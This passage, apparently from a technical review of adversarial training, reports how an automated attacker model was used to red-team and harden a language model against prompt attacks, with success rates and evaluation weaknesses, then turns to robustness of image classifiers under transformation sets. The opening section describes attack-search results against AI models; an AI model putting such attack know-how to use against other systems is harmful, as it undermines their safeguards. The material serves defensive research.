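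OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. In tests on the stronger half and on other kinds of attacks and tasks held out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. When GPT-Red attacked it directly in scenarios from a 2025 contest, fewer than 4% of the attempts succeeded. None of the attacks that people had written for the contest worked.

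These tests have weaknesses. A flaw that GPT-Red never finds would be missing from both the training data and GPT-Red's tests. The human attacks are independent of GPT-Red, but they are fixed texts, and Meta-SecAlign passed tests of that kind before adaptive searches defeated it. GPT-5.6 also differs from earlier models in many other ways.

Results from outside OpenAI suggest real progress. On the 80 agent tasks used by Chen and colleagues, an 800-try search succeeded 86% of the time against GPT-5.2 and 11.3% against GPT-5.5. OpenAI had used attacks from forerunners of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.2. However, the tests let GPT-5.5 reason before answering but not GPT-5.2, which may explain part of the difference.

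Wallace and colleagues say robustness remains far from solved. GPT-Red has so far been trained less on attacks in images, multi-turn conversations, and the jailbreaks that continuous adversarial training mainly targets.

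## What if the set leaves out transformations, or includes wrong ones?

Even a perfect search protects a model only against the transformations in the set. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, give two conditions under which training on a chosen set leads to low error on the alterations that occur in use. The set must include all of those alterations, and every transformation in it must leave the correct label unchanged. Their proof also assumes enough data, an exact search and a family of classifiers that contains the correct one. Adding transformations to cover more alterations makes it easier to include one that changes the correct label.

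### Training on one kind of change and testing on another

In *Beyond Lp Norms*, Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang measured how far protection spreads across five groups of photograph transformations, 24 in total. They trained networks with one random setting of a transformation per image, as in ordinary augmentation, and tested them with the worst of 50 random settings.

On ImageNet, training on a single transformation raised accuracy under that transformation by 27 to 38 points, depending on the group. The table gives the average change, in points, under the other transformations. "Light" means changes in brightness and contrast.

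| Trained on one transformation from | Geometry | Noise | Blur | Light | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | **+10** | +2 | +4 | −2 | 0 |
| Noise | 0 | **+6** | +3 | −4 | 0 |
| Blur | −1 | +3 | **+8** | −6 | 0 |
| Light | 0 | 0 | 0 | **+20** | 0 |
| Weather | −2 | +2 | −1 | −3 | **+9** |

Protection spread to similar transformations but hardly at all to other groups, where the average change was −0.25 points. It spread slightly further on a ten-class version of ImageNet, where other groups gained about two points on average.

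A single network can learn all 24 transformations. When the program picked one at random for each training image, average accuracy across the 24 separate tests rose from 21.4% to 50.0%, and clean accuracy rose from 68.4% to 71.8%. Joint training gained about seven points less than separate training on geometric changes, and no less on noise. An attacker who could choose among all 24 transformations for each photograph would succeed more often than the 50.0% average implies, but Sehwag and colleagues do not report how often.

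A network trained on all 24 transformations for the ten-class version still had 0% accuracy under pixel perturbations of at most 2/255. Adding such perturbations to the training raised this to 64% but lowered accuracy on the other transformations by one to five points. Conversely, norm-ball training did little against rotations and shifts in the tests by Engstrom and colleagues.

### Kinds of change that conflict

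Adding more kinds of change to the set does not always work. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, construct a problem in which no classifier can withstand two kinds of change at once. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability, say, 0.95. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, the sign of the weak features' sum gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

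One attacker may change each feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06 here. This is enough to make the weak features look like those of the opposite label, but not to flip the strong one. A second attacker may change any of the features as long as the sizes of the changes add up to at most 2, which is a norm ball with p = 1. This attacker can flip the strong feature but barely move the sum of the weak ones.

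Now compare an example labelled +1 after the first attack with an example labelled −1 after the second. In both, the strong feature is usually +1 and the weak features have a mean of −0.03. The two follow exactly the same distribution, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. For every classifier h, therefore,

$$\frac{R_{A_\infty}(h) + R_{A_1}(h)}{2} \;\ge\; \frac12$$

where the two terms are the robust risks under the two attackers. Always answering +1 does equally well. Tramèr and Boneh prove a slightly weaker result for pixel perturbations combined with small rotations and shifts.

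Results on real images are less extreme. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, training against several kinds of change usually added 5 to 10 points of error compared with training against each one alone. The true increase may be larger, because Tramèr and Boneh do not mention restarting their searches, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* points out. Their MNIST network also appeared to resist gradient searches with p = 1 and p = 2, but its accuracy was only 52% under searches that use no gradients.

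Tramèr and Boneh trained either on the average loss over the kinds of change or on the worst kind for each image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*, use a compromise. If L₁ to L_K are the losses under K kinds of change, the program chooses weights w that add up to 1 and maximise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k L_k \;-\; \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(w_k-\frac1K\Big)^2$$

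With γ = 0, all the weight goes to the worst kind, and with a very large γ, the weights are equal. If three kinds have losses of 1, 1.5 and 2 and γ is 2, their weights are 0.08, 0.33 and 0.58.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The limits are 0.03 for p = ∞, 0.5 for p = 2 and 12 for p = 1. "Stepwise", the method from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, picks the most damaging kind of change at every search step.

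| Training | Clean | p = ∞ | p = 2 | p = 1 | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = ∞ only | 83.3% | 47.8% | 57.5% | 13.7% | 12.8% |
| p = 2 only | 90.2% | 22.7% | 63.1% | 23.6% | 18.4% |
| Worst kind | 81.0% | 39.2% | 62.0% | 36.0% | 30.8% |
| Average | 84.6% | 40.7% | 65.5% | 58.8% | 40.4% |
| Stepwise | 81.1% | 44.4% | 64.9% | 52.4% | 44.1% |
| Weighted | 81.5% | 46.9% | 64.4% | 52.3% | 46.2% |

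The accuracy of the network trained only with p = ∞ falls from 47.8% to 12.8% when the attacker may choose the kind of change. Training on the worst kind of change did ten points worse than averaging over the kinds, even though it directly optimizes for the measure in the last column. Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that putting all the weight on one kind makes training unstable. On MNIST, however, training on the worst kind beat averaging, 36.9% to 30.5%, so neither method is reliably better. The weighted method did best on both datasets and took about 15% longer than either.

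An attacker can also combine kinds of change, for example a half-size pixel perturbation with a half-size rotation. Tramèr and Boneh prove that an attacker facing a linear classifier gains nothing by mixing perturbations from two norm balls, but can gain by mixing pixel perturbations with rotations and shifts. They saw the same pattern in the neural networks they tested. A model that withstands each kind of change in the set on its own may therefore still fail on a mixture.

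### Widening the set

Several groups have tried to build sets wide enough to protect against changes that nobody listed. They usually test on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, which contain the ordinary test images altered by 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and fog.

*AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) builds on AugMix, an augmentation method that sends an image through three random chains of one to three operations each and blends the results with the original. The operations exclude any that overlap with the test corruptions. AugMix also sets the blending proportions at random, whereas AugMax uses a gradient search to pick the proportions with the highest loss and leaves the operations and their strengths random.

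| Accuracy on corrupted images | Standard training | AugMix | AugMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 71.7% | 89.1% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 47.8% | 65.4% | 68.9% |
| ImageNet-C | 30.9% | 34.6% | 35.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from the random variety, not the search. AugMax also changes how the network rescales its internal values. When a smaller network used the same rescaling with both AugMix and AugMax, the search added 0.9 points on CIFAR-10-C and 1.3 on CIFAR-100-C. The search takes little compute because it adjusts only a few proportions and stops as soon as the network makes a mistake. On ImageNet, AugMax training took 1.5 times as long as AugMix training, while PGD training took ten times as long.

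Calian and colleagues search a much larger set. They take a network that converts one image into another, such as EDSR, which sharpens low-resolution pictures, and use PGD to alter its parameters slightly. Each altered network produces a different distortion, so nobody has to write the distortions by hand.

On CIFAR-10-C, this search alone reduced the average error from 29.4% to 15.5%. AugMix alone reached 12.3%, and DeepAugment, which distorts such networks at random, reached 11.9%. The two random methods together reached 8.0%, and adding the search lowered this only to 7.8%. The search helped more on ImageNet-C, where errors are conventionally scaled so that AlexNet, an older network, scores 100. The two random methods together scored 70.1, and adding a search over four image-to-image networks lowered this to 62.9.

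Calian and colleagues also checked their first condition directly. For 640 corrupted images, they looked for altered parameters that would turn the clean image into the corrupted one. EDSR could reproduce most of the 15 corruptions well, but not snow or brightness changes.

In their results for ordinary adversarial training, as in the 24-transformation study, the gains extended to only some kinds of transformation. Training in a norm ball with p = 2 cut the error on noisy images from 43.0% to 13.9%, but cut the error on weather effects only from 19.8% to 19.3%.

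A set can also come from examples of real changes. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, collect pairs of images in which one is an altered version of the other, such as the same room under different lighting. They train a generator g that takes an image x and a short list of numbers z, and define the set as

$$\{\,g(z,x) : \|z\|\le\epsilon\,\}$$

A program can then run PGD on z instead of the pixels. Wong and Kolter propose two tests for such a set, using pairs held out of training. The set should contain a close copy of each real altered image, and random draws from it should be likely to produce such images. On CIFAR-10 corruptions, the closest member of the set had an average squared error of 0.005, and a random member had 0.029. They report that training on this set improved accuracy on the kinds of corruption in the pairs and on others.

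The first test detects only omissions, so a norm ball large enough to contain every possible image would pass it. The second test makes such a set less attractive for random augmentation, but a worst-case search ignores how likely each member of the set is.

### When a transformation changes the label

If the set includes half turns, a 6 can become a 9 that is still labeled "6". Suppose 6s and 9s are equally common and a half turn makes each look exactly like the other, and let q be the probability the network gives to the digit a person would read.

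With random augmentation that turns one image in ten upside down, nine tenths of the images that look like a 9 have the label "9". The average loss is lowest when the network gives that label a probability q of 0.9, so it still reads upright 6s and 9s correctly. Adversarial training instead uses whichever copy of each digit, upright or upside-down, has the higher loss. At q = 0.9, the upright copy has a loss of 0.11 and the upside-down copy 2.30, so the network trains only on upside-down copies. This lowers q until both copies have the same loss, at q = 0.5, where the network can no longer tell a 6 from a 9, even upright.

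Averaging protects the network only if wrong labels are rare. If the program turned half of the images upside down, random augmentation would also lead to q = 0.5. Training on the maximum loss leads to q = 0.5 however rare the half turn is.

A set that includes upside-down copies also distorts testing. A classifier that reads every digit as a person would has a robust accuracy of 0% on 6s and 9s, because it reads an upside-down 6 as a 9 and an upside-down 9 as a 6. A classifier that answers "6" for all of them scores 50%.

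Experiments with very wide sets show drops in accuracy that fit this account. Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested a version of their method, AdvMax, that also searches over the strength of each operation and adds a further spatial distortion. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 56.6% on clean images, compared with 78.0% for standard training, and 38.7% on corrupted images, compared with 48.5%. They attribute the drops to a lack of variety in the training images, but images distorted beyond recognition would have a similar effect, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

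Calian and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Two of their four image-to-image networks blur pictures, which severely distorts images of 32 by 32 pixels even when the parameters change very little. Searching over these networks lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.2% to 78.3% with one and 75.2% with the other, and hardly reduced the error on corrupted images. To prevent this, the program measures the structural similarity between the clean and the altered image and weakens the distortion if the similarity is too low. Similarity is only a proxy for whether the label is still correct, since a small stroke can turn one digit into another while most of the image stays the same.

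### Transformations written by language models

Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov (2026), in *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, let language models write augmentation programs instead of choosing from a fixed list. They compared the results with 6,000 random combinations of one to three standard operations. After a first round of scoring, they trained a network with each of the best candidates for 20 passes through the data.

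| Best accuracy on unaltered images | No augmentation | 6,000 combinations | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.6% | 81.2% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.4% | 50.3% | 58.3% |
| SVHN | 93.5% | 93.9% | 95.9% |

The best program for CIFAR-100 was one of only ten that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, wrote without extra training. The other two best programs came from a version of the same model trained on earlier results, including those from the 6,000 combinations.

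The comparison may exaggerate the models' advantage. In the first round, Shrestha and colleagues scored each candidate after a single pass through the data, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 this score was almost uncorrelated with final accuracy. Picking the top ten of 6,000 by this score can favour transformations that help only early in training. They did not retrain a random sample of the combinations, which would have shown how much the selection mattered. Each result also comes from a single training run.

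They measured only ordinary accuracy, which is a weak check on whether the labels are still correct. A program that spoils one image in a hundred may barely lower average accuracy, so it could still be selected, and a worst-case search would then pick out the spoiled images. For example, two of the 60 rewritten news articles that annotators checked for *MANTIS* did not preserve the factual claims. If changing the claims also changes the correct label, choosing the version with the highest loss will tend to select those rewrites.
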